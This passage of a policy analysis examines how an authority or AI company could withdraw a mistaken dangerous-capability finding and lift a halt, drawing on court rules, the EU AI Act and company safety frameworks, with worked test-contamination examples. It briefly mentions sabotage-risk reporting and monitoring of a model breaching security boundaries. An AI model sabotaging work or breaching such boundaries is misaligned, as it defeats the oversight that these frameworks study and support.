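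A randomised survey would be more useful than general polls about trust in AI companies, which would not settle the question because trust can change for many other reasons. Researchers could describe an authority that withdraws a finding and explains why, one that keeps a finding it knows to be doubtful, and one that a newspaper exposes for keeping such a finding, then ask participants how they would respond to the next warning. The participants should include officials, evaluators and company staff, because they act on threshold findings. Some of them would have to obey a halt whether or not they believed the finding, so the cry-wolf effect could be weaker than it is for tornadoes.

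### Correcting an error or being caught

With a false storm warning, everybody can see that the storm did not come. The public cannot see that a halted model is harmless, so an authority may be tempted to hide its mistake. Let A be the credibility it loses by announcing a correction, C the credibility it loses if someone else exposes the error, and q the chance of exposure. Considering only its reputation, the authority should announce the correction when

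A < q × C

If being caught damages credibility three times as much as confessing, then confessing does less expected damage whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three. Fetterman and Sassenberg's results suggest that being caught is more damaging than confessing, at least for scientists, but nobody has measured the ratio for regulators or AI companies. This comparison also leaves out the continuing losses from the wrongful halt, which make an early correction more valuable to society.

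In the Novaya Zemlya case, the error was almost certain to be exposed because seismologists in several countries had the data. The delay could not hide the error and gave critics a second complaint. Exposure is much less likely when the evidence behind a finding is confidential. Concern for its reputation alone may then not persuade an authority to correct itself, which is another reason to give outside experts access to the evidence and permission to publish disagreements.

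## Legal standards for reopening a settled finding

An authority that is reluctant to admit a mistake might not reopen a finding unless someone else can force it to. Courts and agencies have long had rules on who may ask for a finding to be reopened, what evidence they need and how long they have to ask. Anyone drafting a rule for AI halts is likely to borrow from these, although they were not written with AI in mind and some parts would work badly.

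### Why law protects settled decisions

The leading English case on new evidence is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Ladd v Marshall* (1954). Lord Justice Hodson relied on a Latin maxim that it is in the public interest for lawsuits to end. He also quoted Lord Loreburn's 1910 view that someone who has won a judgment is entitled to keep it unless there are "very solid grounds" for taking it away. Without a rule like this, the loser could keep bringing the same case until a judge agreed.

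People also act on decisions in ways that are hard to undo. In *Canadian National Railway Company, Grand Trunk Corporation* (2002), the Surface Transportation Board, the US rail regulator, refused to expand a condition it had attached to a 1999 merger, partly because so much time had passed since the merger went ahead.

Finality gives each side a reason to search thoroughly the first time. The law allows exceptions to it because a party may still lose for lack of evidence that it could not have found.

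These reasons apply only partly to halts. No private party is entitled to a halt the way a winning litigant is entitled to money, and lifting a halt is much easier than undoing a merger. A lawsuit usually settles what happened in the past, whereas a halt is justified only while the model is still thought to be dangerous. But endless repetition is a greater worry with halts, because a company that can keep submitting retests may eventually pass one by luck. An authority should therefore be more willing to copy the limits on repeated requests than the limits on late ones.

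### Three tests that courts use

Rule 60 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as worded in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 60*, allows a US federal court to release a party from a final judgment because of "newly discovered evidence". The evidence must be something a reasonably diligent party could not have found in time to ask for a new trial, which it must do within 28 days of the judgment. Under this part of the rule, the party must bring the new evidence within a reasonable time and no more than a year after the judgment, even if it has a good reason for the delay.

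The rule sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be, but judges usually ask whether it would probably have changed the result. They are strict about diligence, so a party that could have found the evidence in time loses even if the evidence proves that the judgment was wrong. Lexplug's *Kimberly Marroquin v. City of Los Angeles* describes a case in which one side argued that diligence should not matter when the new evidence is conclusive. A note by the law firm Severson on what appears to be the same case reports that the court refused to make this exception.

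*Ladd v Marshall* concerned the sale of a bungalow. James Ladd said he had secretly paid the owner, Mr Marshall, £1,000 in cash to get round a legal limit on the price. The sale fell through, and Marshall denied receiving the money. Marshall's wife testified that she did not remember any payment. After obtaining a divorce decree, she said she had lied and had seen Ladd hand the money over. Ladd then asked the Court of Appeal to hear her new account.

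Lord Justice Denning set three conditions for new evidence:

- the party could not have obtained it for the trial with reasonable diligence
- it would probably have an important influence on the result, though it need not be decisive
- it is apparently credible, though it need not be beyond dispute

Ladd lost because Denning did not find the new account of the witness, Mrs Marshall, credible. He wanted a good reason for her first lie and good grounds for believing her second account. Proof that someone had bribed or coerced her, or a well-explained mistake, might have been enough, but he did not believe that she had been afraid of her husband.

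A similar problem arises when a halted model tests negative on a retest. The second score does not explain the first, though evidence of contamination might.

English courts can also reopen a finding without deciding whether it was wrong. 3PB's *Cache in the attic*, a note by a group of barristers, describes a High Court decision of February 2026. A lower court had found that a declaration of trust was forged. The claimant later received screenshots of emails in which the defendant seemed to acknowledge his 1% share of the property, but the defendant said the emails were forged too. The judge admitted the screenshots and ordered a retrial on the forgery question. Similarly, an authority could accept new evidence about a doubtful threshold finding and order a retest without declaring the model harmless.

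The English test is more flexible when the original decision came from a public body. Fieldfisher's *Fresh evidence* summarises a 2014 case about a trainee doctor and the medical regulator, in which the High Court held that a party need not meet all three conditions if justice requires the court to hear the evidence. According to the case summary *Conditions for new evidence on appeal*, the head of the Court of Appeal said in 1984 that *Ladd v Marshall* "has as such no place" in public law. The looser test is probably the better model for a government's threshold finding, which is much more like a regulator's decision than a private property dispute.

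The strictest of the three tests applies between countries. Judgments of the International Court of Justice are final and without appeal under Article 60 of its Statute. Article 61 allows a country to apply for revision if it has discovered a fact that would have been decisive and that neither it nor the court knew at the time of the judgment. The country's ignorance must not be due to negligence, and it must apply within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment. Brant traces the wording to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907.

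| | US Rule 60(b)(2) | *Ladd v Marshall* | Article 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligence | Party could not have found the evidence in time to seek a new trial | Party could not have obtained the evidence for the trial | Party's ignorance was not due to negligence |
| Weight | Would probably change the result (from case law, not the rule) | Probably an important influence, and apparently credible | Decisive |
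| Novelty | Newly discovered | Not available for use at the trial | Unknown to the court and the party, but already a fact at the time |
| Deadline | Reasonable time, at most one year from judgment | Time limit for appeals, which the court can extend | Six months from discovery and ten years from judgment |

Asking a court to reopen a judgment does not normally suspend it. In the US, filing such a motion leaves the judgment in force, and the International Court of Justice may require a country to comply before considering revision. The equivalent for AI would be to keep the halt in place while the authority considers the request. This is sensible for a two-week review but would be much harder to defend if the review took two years.

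### How Article 61 has worked

Geiß (2003) notes that the court had until recently ruled on only one request for revision. It refused that one and then refused two more in 2003, each time because the request failed at least one of the conditions.

The first concerned the seabed between Tunisia and Libya. In 1982 the court drew part of the boundary at about 26 degrees east of north, partly because both countries had seemed to follow that line when granting oil concessions. Tunisia later obtained the exact coordinates of a Libyan concession, which showed that its edge ran at about 25 degrees. Tunisia argued that the court had relied on a mistaken belief that the two countries' concessions lined up.

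In *Application for Revision and Interpretation of the Judgment of 24 February 1982* (1985), the court refused Tunisia's request because Tunisia could have found the coordinates earlier. Libya had not published them, but the public could consult its petroleum register, and a consulting firm had obtained them in 1976. Tunisia said it had repeatedly asked Libya for the document without success. The court replied that a country negotiating a sea boundary should use other lawful means to get the information if the other side does not cooperate.

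The International Court of Justice also held that the coordinates were not decisive. It had defined the boundary by two fixed points, chosen after weighing several considerations. With the exact coordinates, it might have worded the judgment differently but would have drawn the same line.

Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice decided that it had the power to hear the case. Yugoslavia asked the court to revise that judgment after the United Nations admitted it as a new member in November 2000. It argued that the admission revealed that in 1996 it had not been a party to the court's Statute and had not been bound by the part of the convention that gave the court its power. In *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 July 1996* (2003), the court rejected the request because a new fact must have existed at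 the time of the judgment. The admission came four years later, and the court did not accept Yugoslavia's conclusions from it as facts that existed in 1996.

This condition separates corrections from remedies quite well. A company that discovers a scoring error in the original test could use a rule like Article 61, but a company that adds a filter to its model after a halt could not, because it is relying on a later event.

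In 1992, El Salvador lost a border dispute with Honduras. It had argued that the river Goascorán had suddenly changed course and that the border still followed the old riverbed, but the judgment noted that there was no scientific evidence for that old course. On September 10, 2002, one day before the ten-year deadline, El Salvador applied to have the judgment revised. It submitted scientific, technical and historical studies suggesting that the river had moved, probably during a cyclone in 1762. It also submitted new copies of an 18th-century chart and an expedition report, which a library in Chicago had kept.

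The judges in *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 September 1992* (2003) rejected El Salvador's request by four votes to one because the new evidence was not decisive. They held that El Salvador had lost because its conduct in the 19th century did not fit its later claim to the old riverbed, so it did not matter whether the river had moved. The new copies of the chart and the report differed from the known copies only in small details, and supported the original decision.

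Judge Paolillo dissented. He thought that El Salvador had lost in 1992 because it could not prove that the river had moved, so proof that it had moved would be decisive. The judges disagreed more about how to read the old judgment than about the river. A similar dispute could easily arise if an authority lists a test score, an expert opinion and a long-term trend in a threshold finding without explaining whether the finding would stand if one of them proved wrong. The authority should explain this when it makes the finding, before anyone knows which piece of evidence will fail.

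The court took 16 months to refuse Tunisia's request, 21 months to refuse Yugoslavia's and 15 months to refuse El Salvador's. In each case it ruled only on whether the request met the conditions, and it would have considered the substance in a second stage if the request had succeeded. Countries can wait that long for a ruling on a border, but an AI developer would probably have replaced the halted model before the first stage ended.

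### New evidence and old mistakes in US agencies

Agency findings are closer to a threshold finding, because agencies often regulate what a company may do from now on. The main US case on reopening them is the Supreme Court's *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers* (1987). The commission, which regulated railroads, had approved a set of mergers in 1982 and allowed two other railroads to run trains on the merged company's tracks. Six months later, a union asked it to declare that those railroads could not use their own crews on the new routes. The commission refused, then refused to reconsider, and the union went to court.

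The law gave the commission power to reopen a case at any time for "material error, new evidence, or substantially changed circumstances". The U.S. Supreme Court held that courts can review a refusal to reopen only when the request relied on new evidence or changed circumstances, not when it merely claimed that the commission made a mistake on the evidence it already had. Even when review is available, the reviewing court asks only whether the refusal was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. By its own account, the Supreme Court had overturned only one such refusal by the commission.

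Justice Scalia reasoned that anyone who thinks an agency has made a mistake can appeal the original order, within 60 days in this case. If a refusal to reconsider started a new appeal period, a party could avoid the deadline by asking the agency to reconsider. Someone with new facts could not have raised them in the original appeal, so a court should be able to review the refusal. The union lost because it had no new facts.

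Four of the nine justices agreed that the union should lose but rejected the distinction. Justice Stevens pointed out that the law lists error alongside new evidence and treats them the same. He also thought the majority's fear was exaggerated, since an agency could still reject a late request for being late. The distinction has lasted, however. The D.C. Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, applied it to the village of Barrington, which wanted to reopen the 2008 approval of a railway purchase, and held that it had no power to consider the village's claims of material error.

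For AI, the distinction would be between contamination discovered later and a misreading of results already in the file. If an authority confused two columns of test scores and halted the wrong model, the US approach would require the company to appeal within the deadline. If the company missed it, the authority could still correct the mistake, but no court could make it do so. An authority as reluctant to correct itself as US officials were after the Novaya Zemlya tremor might leave the mistake in place for a long time.

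Scalia's argument is reasonable for an order that people have already relied on, but weaker for a halt, which causes further losses every day. A mistake that anyone can see in the existing file is the easiest to correct, since nobody needs to run another test. An independent reviewer could screen such claims quickly and reject any that only repeat an earlier argument.

### The duty to keep looking

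All the rules so far wait for somebody to bring new evidence. Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health puts the burden on the government that took the precaution. The agreement, which came into force in 1995, normally requires governments to base such measures on scientific evidence. Article 5.7 lets a government act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, subject to four requirements:

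- the scientific evidence is insufficient
- the government bases the measure on the relevant information it has
- it seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period

The government must meet the first two requirements to adopt the measure and the other two to keep it. Japan failed to meet the last two in a dispute with the United States over imported fruit. Japan required exporters to show separately for each variety that their treatment killed codling moths. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Japan had neither sought the necessary information nor reviewed the rule within a reasonable period. About four years had passed since the agreement came into force, and the information would have been fairly easy to collect.

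This is the closest legal match for a precautionary finding, which also rests on evidence acknowledged to be incomplete. It addresses the problem that kept cyclamate off the US market, because there no one had to renew the case against it.

Article 5.7 has two weaknesses as a model for AI. It does not say how long a reasonable period is, and a provisional measure does not expire when the government neglects its duties, so another government has to bring a complaint, which can take years. A rule for AI halts could fix both weaknesses by setting a date on which a precautionary halt ends unless the authority publishes a review and renews it. However, the halt on a dangerous model could then lapse because the authority was slow or short of staff. A safer rule would keep the halt in place but transfer the decision to an independent panel after that date.

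### A contamination log found eight months later

An example makes the differences between these rules clearer. Suppose an authority halts the release of a model on January 10 because of its score on a 100-question hacking test. Before the test, a data-filtering program had logged that 60 of the questions and their solutions were in the model's training data, but the people who ran the test never saw the log. An engineer finds it on September 10, and a month later the company asks the authority to reopen the finding.

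The result depends mostly on who had the log. In the first version of the example, the company had it on its own servers. In the second, an outside data supplier had it and had assured the company before the test that there was no overlap.

| Rule | Log on the company's servers | Log held by the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 60(b)(2) | Probably fails on diligence | Probably succeeds |
| *Ladd v Marshall* | Probably fails on diligence, unless the court relaxes the test | Probably succeeds |
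| Article 61 | Fails on negligence | Succeeds if the log is decisive |
| US agency rule | Authority may reopen, and a court may review a refusal if the log counts as new evidence | Same, with a better argument that the log is new |
| Article 5.7 | Authority has to consider the log in its review | Same |

The company has met every deadline in this example. If it had waited seven months after finding the log, it would have missed both the six-month limit under Article 61 and the one-year limit under the US court rule. If the engineer had found the log after 13 months and the company had applied immediately, the application would have been too late only under the US court rule.

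The rules also differ on how much weight new evidence must carry. If the test score was the only evidence against the model, the log is decisive. But if experts had also watched the model break into a hardened browser, as they did with Astra, the finding could stand without the score, and the log would fail under Article 61 for the same reason as El Salvador's studies. It might still satisfy the English test, which requires only an important influence. Under any of the rules, the sensible response would be to retest the model on clean questions.

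The company might instead have given the authority the log in January, in an appendix that nobody read. The International Court of Justice treats everything in its case file as known to both the court and the parties, so under its standard the log would not be new. Under the US agency rule, the company would be alleging an error on the existing record, and a court could not review a refusal to reopen. The company would then have fewer rights than one whose supplier had concealed the log, despite having disclosed more. An AI rule should avoid this by treating evidence as new if the authority did not consider it when making the finding.

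It is also doubtful whether diligence should decide the matter. The lifting rule depends on how likely the model is to have the capability, and the log changes that probability by the same amount no matter who mislaid it. In the earlier worked example, discarding a worthless positive result was enough to justify lifting the halt if a wrongful resumption was five times as bad as a wrongful halt. Refusing to look at the log would punish the company for its carelessness, but also users who did nothing wrong.

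Dropping the requirement completely would give companies little reason to search for contamination before a test, because they could wait for the result and search only if it was bad. A dishonest company might even keep quiet about a known leak so it could use it as an excuse later. A better rule would require a signed contamination search before every threshold test. If evidence of a leak emerges later, the authority should accept it, fine the company for a careless search, and make it pay for the retest.

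### Why a retest may not count as newly discovered

A retest with a better method is often the most useful evidence about a halted model, but it may not qualify under these rules. Suppose the authority halts a model in January, and in June testers develop a more realistic hacking test, which the model fails. If the method was available in January, the company could have used it then, so the result does not meet the diligence requirement. If the method was not available, the company was not negligent, but the result may not meet the novelty requirement because it did not exist in January.

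US courts usually require newly discovered evidence to concern facts that existed at the time of the trial, and they have often rejected expert reports that a party commissioned only after losing. The company could reply that the model already lacked the ability in January and that the June test only revealed this. That is a good argument if the company has preserved the model unchanged, but it fails if the company has retrained it, because the test would then describe a model that did not exist in January.

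El Salvador and Honduras argued about almost the same point. El Salvador said that new evidence could itself be a new fact. Honduras replied that a fact is different from the evidence for it, that only a new fact allows revision, and that El Salvador could have commissioned its studies before 1992. El Salvador blamed the delay on its civil war. The International Court of Justice did not decide who was right, because it had already found that the studies were not decisive.

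A strict rule like Article 61 could have prevented the correction of the saccharin finding. The deadline for challenging the 1981 listing would have passed in 1991, nine years before the government withdrew the listing, and much of the research on the rats' tumours might not have counted as the discovery of an existing fact. The petition that led to the withdrawal did not have to explain why the evidence was late.

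Another part of Rule 60 suits retests better. It allows a US court to change a judgment when applying it in future is "no longer equitable". Parties use it mainly against injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. They must show a significant change in the facts or the law and act within a reasonable time, but the one-year limit does not apply. A halt is much more like an injunction than an award of money. The "changed circumstances" ground in US railroad law serves a similar purpose, and the EU AI Act lets some developers request a reassessment.

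Under these provisions, a halt can end without anyone deciding whether the original finding was wrong. That may be appropriate for a precautionary finding, but the record should still show whether the halt ended because the June test cleared the original model or because the company had made the model safer.

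## What AI laws and company frameworks say about withdrawing a finding

The European Union's AI Act has a procedure for undoing an official decision that an AI model poses exceptional risks. The current frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no clause on withdrawing a threshold finding, so anyone correcting one would have to adapt the companies' rules for making findings.

### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

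The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models present "systemic risk". They must test the models for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. This classification does not itself halt anything, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, has a separate power to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

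The law presumes that a model belongs in the category if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model based on criteria that include the model's size, training computation, test results and number of users.

How a developer can contest a systemic-risk classification depends on how the model came to be classified. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* page, a developer that notifies the Commission can include arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The developer has to demonstrate this, and if the Commission rejects the arguments, the classification stands.

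A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment later. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the conditions:

- the developer must give reasons that are "objective, detailed and new"
- those reasons must have arisen since the designation
- at least six months must have passed since the designation
- if the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again

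The Commission must take the request into account, but it "may decide to reassess", so it can also decline.

This right covers only models that the Commission designated itself. If a model qualified because of its training computation and the Commission rejected the developer's arguments, the developer has no right under this paragraph to try again. This gap is strange because the rejected arguments were about the model's risks, and better evidence about those may well appear later, even though the operation count is unlikely to turn out wrong.

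The EU wording on new reasons is almost the reverse of the International Court of Justice's rule, which accepts only facts that already existed at the time of the judgment. A retest with a better method would therefore qualify more easily under the EU wording than under the Court's rule. Contamination is a harder case because the leak happened before the designation, even if somebody discovered it later. The sensible reading is that the discovery counts as a new reason, but the text leaves room to argue. A safety filter added after the designation would probably not help, because the criteria concern what a model can do and how many people use it, not how well its developer protects it.

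The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 to simplify how the rules are put into practice. A developer preparing a request should work from the amended version.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI could withdraw a finding by running its ordinary procedure again, and the board could reverse the result. But the company's leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, so the chief executive or a delegate could withdraw a Critical finding without an expert recommendation.

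The procedure is better suited to making a first finding than to correcting a mistaken one. The group may conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold if its automated test scores stayed below their indicative thresholds. A contaminated score will usually be above its indicative threshold, and the only guidance on discounting it is that the group should consider the "methodological robustness" of the results. The framework has a fast track for dangers that develop quickly, but none for clearing a model.

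Under a literal reading of OpenAI's rule, a halt on a Critical model lasts until the company has specified adequate safeguards, even if the model turns out to be harmless. OpenAI would presumably say that the rule no longer applied in that case, but it would be better to put this in writing before a dispute.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, some tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score on them does not establish that the model has it. If OpenAI applies this consistently, learning that such a test had leaked does not remove any proof of danger, because the high score was never proof. The company would still lack a low score on a clean test, which could help rule the capability out.

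When OpenAI approves a model under this second framework, it records why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. Positive findings would be much easier to correct later if they came with a similar statement of the evidence that would overturn them.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's halt commitment is narrower than it used to be. Its original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, citing doubts about pausing unilaterally.

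The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay development and release in two situations if a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it delays until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it delays until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

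The first of these delays can also end because Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Ending the delay for this reason would be neither a correction nor a remedy, because the model would be as capable as before and no better protected. A company in this position should say plainly that it ended the delay because a competitor had made progress.

Anthropic's policy has no withdrawal clause, but it creates regular opportunities to withdraw a finding. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report. A mistaken finding should therefore come up for review at least twice a year without anyone having to request it.

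But the reports only have to cover released models and some models in internal use. If Anthropic halted a model and nobody used it, the model could drop out of the reports, and the finding might never come up again. In the reports, Anthropic must also reconsider certain decisions to use a model internally in light of new information, but it has no matching duty to reconsider decisions to hold a model back.

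The rules on outside review have a similar flaw. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. If the company concludes that the model never crossed the threshold, the requirement no longer applies, so a withdrawal could receive less outside scrutiny than the original finding. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can still request a review and should do so whenever Anthropic withdraws a finding.

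An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required a follow-up assessment while the company was upgrading a model's safeguards. The assessment was meant to confirm that the model did not need even stronger protections, so it was also a check for danger the company had missed.

Anthropic has also acted on doubt without making a finding. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. If the doubt later proves groundless, Anthropic has no finding to withdraw. This works well for a report, which is a small burden, but a company could hardly halt a model without explaining what it suspected.

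The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A finding made under one wording might not hold under the next, even if nobody learned anything new about the model.

### Google's framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets "critical capability levels". Slightly below each level, it sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may soon reach that level. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consulting internal and external experts as needed. If the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, Google may adjust the alert threshold.

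This is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to a rule for false alarms, and it could easily make matters worse. Suppose a model scores 80 on a test with an alert threshold of 65, but only because the questions leaked. If Google then raised the threshold to 85, the next model could score 80 through its own ability without triggering the alert. Raising the threshold makes sense when it was too low for the danger. If the test was faulty, Google should replace the questions and leave the threshold alone.

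Under its framework, Google reassesses later versions of a model when they show meaningful new capabilities. The framework has no equivalent provision for reassessing a model when an earlier test turns out to be wrong. Internal governance bodies, which the framework does not name, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

| | EU AI Act, Article 52 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
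| Explicit way to undo a finding | Yes, for models the Commission designated | No | No | No, only for alert thresholds |
| Who would decide | European Commission | Chief executive or delegate, subject to the board | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Outside check on the company | The Commission itself | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional |
| Regular review of findings | No, the developer must ask | No | Every three to six months, for models in the reports | No |
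| Limit on repeat requests | One every six months | None | None | None |
| Publication | Public list of classified models | Test results for major releases | Risk Reports, with some redactions | No rule for withdrawals |

### A leaked test under each set of rules

Suppose a test of AI research ability has 100 tasks, and a score of 65 is a sign of dangerous ability. A model solves 80. This is the main evidence for a finding that it has crossed the threshold, and its developer halts further training. Two weeks later, an engineer discovers that the solutions to 60 of the tasks were in the training data. The model had solved 58 of those 60, but only 22 of the other 40. (All the figures are invented.)

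The model scored 55% on the 40 clean tasks, which is below the mark. But 40 tasks are too few to show that its true success rate is below the mark, since that rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 69%. If the developer replaced the 60 leaked tasks with new ones of the same difficulty and the model again solved 55% overall, the range would narrow to about 45% to 64%, with its upper end just below the mark. The best next step is therefore to write 60 new tasks and run the unchanged model on them. The rules differ on whether and when anyone has to do this.

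OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could ask for a deep dive, and leadership could then accept or reject its conclusion. But the framework sets no deadline for reopening the finding. OpenAI publishes test results for major releases, but a model whose training has stopped may never be released.

At Anthropic, the correction would belong in the next Risk Report, which could be up to six months away. Anthropic could publish it earlier but would not have to. If the model was not in use, the report might not have to mention it. At Google, the experts who assess how close the model is to the critical level could take the leak into account if somebody asked them to look again.

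If the European Commission had designated the model because of the test, the developer could not ask for a reassessment for another five and a half months. By then it would have missed the deadline of about two months for challenging the decision in the EU's courts. A reassessment request would probably fail, because training a model this capable almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations, so the law would presume that it belonged in the category whatever it scored on the test.

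Each company could also check the test result against whether AI research has actually sped up. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic considers whether AI progress has doubled in speed, and one of Google's critical levels depends on whether its models have already accelerated AI development. Leaked test questions cannot distort these measures. If research has not sped up, that supports correcting the finding, but only weakly if the model is new and staff have hardly used it.

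### Who should have to prove what

Anyone drafting a better rule has to decide first who carries the burden of proof. The developer is a good choice because it holds the model, the training data and the records that would reveal a leak. But no developer can fully prove that its model lacks a capability, so a harmless model could stay halted forever.

Dividing the burden would be fairer. The developer should have to show that the original test was faulty and estimate how much the fault matters. The authority should then have to show that its remaining evidence still justifies the halt, or specify a retest that would settle the question. In the example, the developer would produce the record of the 60 leaked tasks, and the authority could no longer rely on the score of 80. This does not work if the authority has no technical staff, because it cannot judge the developer's claim or design the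 retest.

### Whether the halt continues during the review

Keeping the halt in force protects the public if the finding was right, and it discourages developers from filing weak requests just to resume work. But it also lets an authority prolong a wrongful halt by working slowly.

OpenAI sets a time limit for ruling out a different kind of alarm. When its monitoring system reports that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the report is a false positive. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

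The review of a threshold finding needs weeks rather than minutes, and the halt should stay in place during the review because the authority has already found reason for concern. The authority should be bound by a deadline for completing the review. If it misses the deadline, the developer could resume the work that is easiest to reverse, but not training if the finding concerns automated AI research.

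### Who should run the retest

Independent testers have no product to sell and are less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes. But few people have the necessary skills, and giving outsiders access to a possibly dangerous model creates security risks. Outside testers also need time to learn how to get the best performance from the model. If they are rushed, they could use it badly and clear it when it is dangerous.

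Anthropic's criteria for external reviewers would be a good starting point for reviewing a withdrawal. Reviewers must understand how tests can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company. They have 30 days to comment publicly and can disagree with the company's conclusions, but Anthropic asks them to comment on a report, not to rerun the tests. For a withdrawal, at least one outside team should choose new tasks and examine the model's attempts, even if the company's engineers operate the equipment.

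### Expiry dates and repeated requests

If an authority misses the date for renewing a precautionary halt, an independent panel should decide whether to renew it, because letting the halt end automatically is dangerous. Let H be the loss from a wrongful halt. If there is a 20% chance that the model has the capability, and a wrongful resumption is five times as bad as a wrongful halt, the expected loss is 1H from letting the halt lapse and 0.8H from keeping it. If a wrongful resumption is 50 times as bad, the expected loss from letting the halt lapse rises to 10H.

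Article 52's six-month wait limits repeated requests, which keeps officials from spending all their time on one determined company. It also gives a dangerous model fewer chances to pass by luck. If the model has a 10% chance of passing each independent retest, its chance of passing at least once in a year is 19% with two attempts and 72% with monthly attempts.

But the wait also delays corrections that don't depend on luck. In the example, the developer has a record of exactly which answers leaked, and waiting six months won't make that record more convincing. A better rule would allow a request at any time if the developer can point to a specific fault in the evidence, and apply the waiting period only to requests to retake a sound test.

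If the authority also counts every attempt, a developer gains little by asking for more tests, so the waiting period could be much shorter than six months. Developers would have to register each test before running it, or they could report only the results they liked.

### Publishing the mistake

Apart from the authority's fear for its reputation, the strongest objection to publishing a withdrawal is that the explanation may reveal test questions or dangerous technical details.

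Existing publication rules could miss a withdrawal or leave it unexplained. The Commission's public list of systemic-risk models would show that a model had been removed, but not why. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. That should cover a rewritten threshold, but not a lower rating for one model, which leaves the framework unchanged. The reported change to GPT-5's biology rating came to light through a newspaper, which shows that a reversal can easily go unannounced.

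Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports let the company remove dangerous or confidential material from the public version, but it must disclose that it has done so and aim to give a brief reason. If there is an external review, the reviewers see nearly everything and comment on whether the redactions were justified. This is a reasonable compromise that a company withdrawing a finding could also adopt. It could publish the model version, the type of error and the retest result, and show the test questions only to the reviewers.
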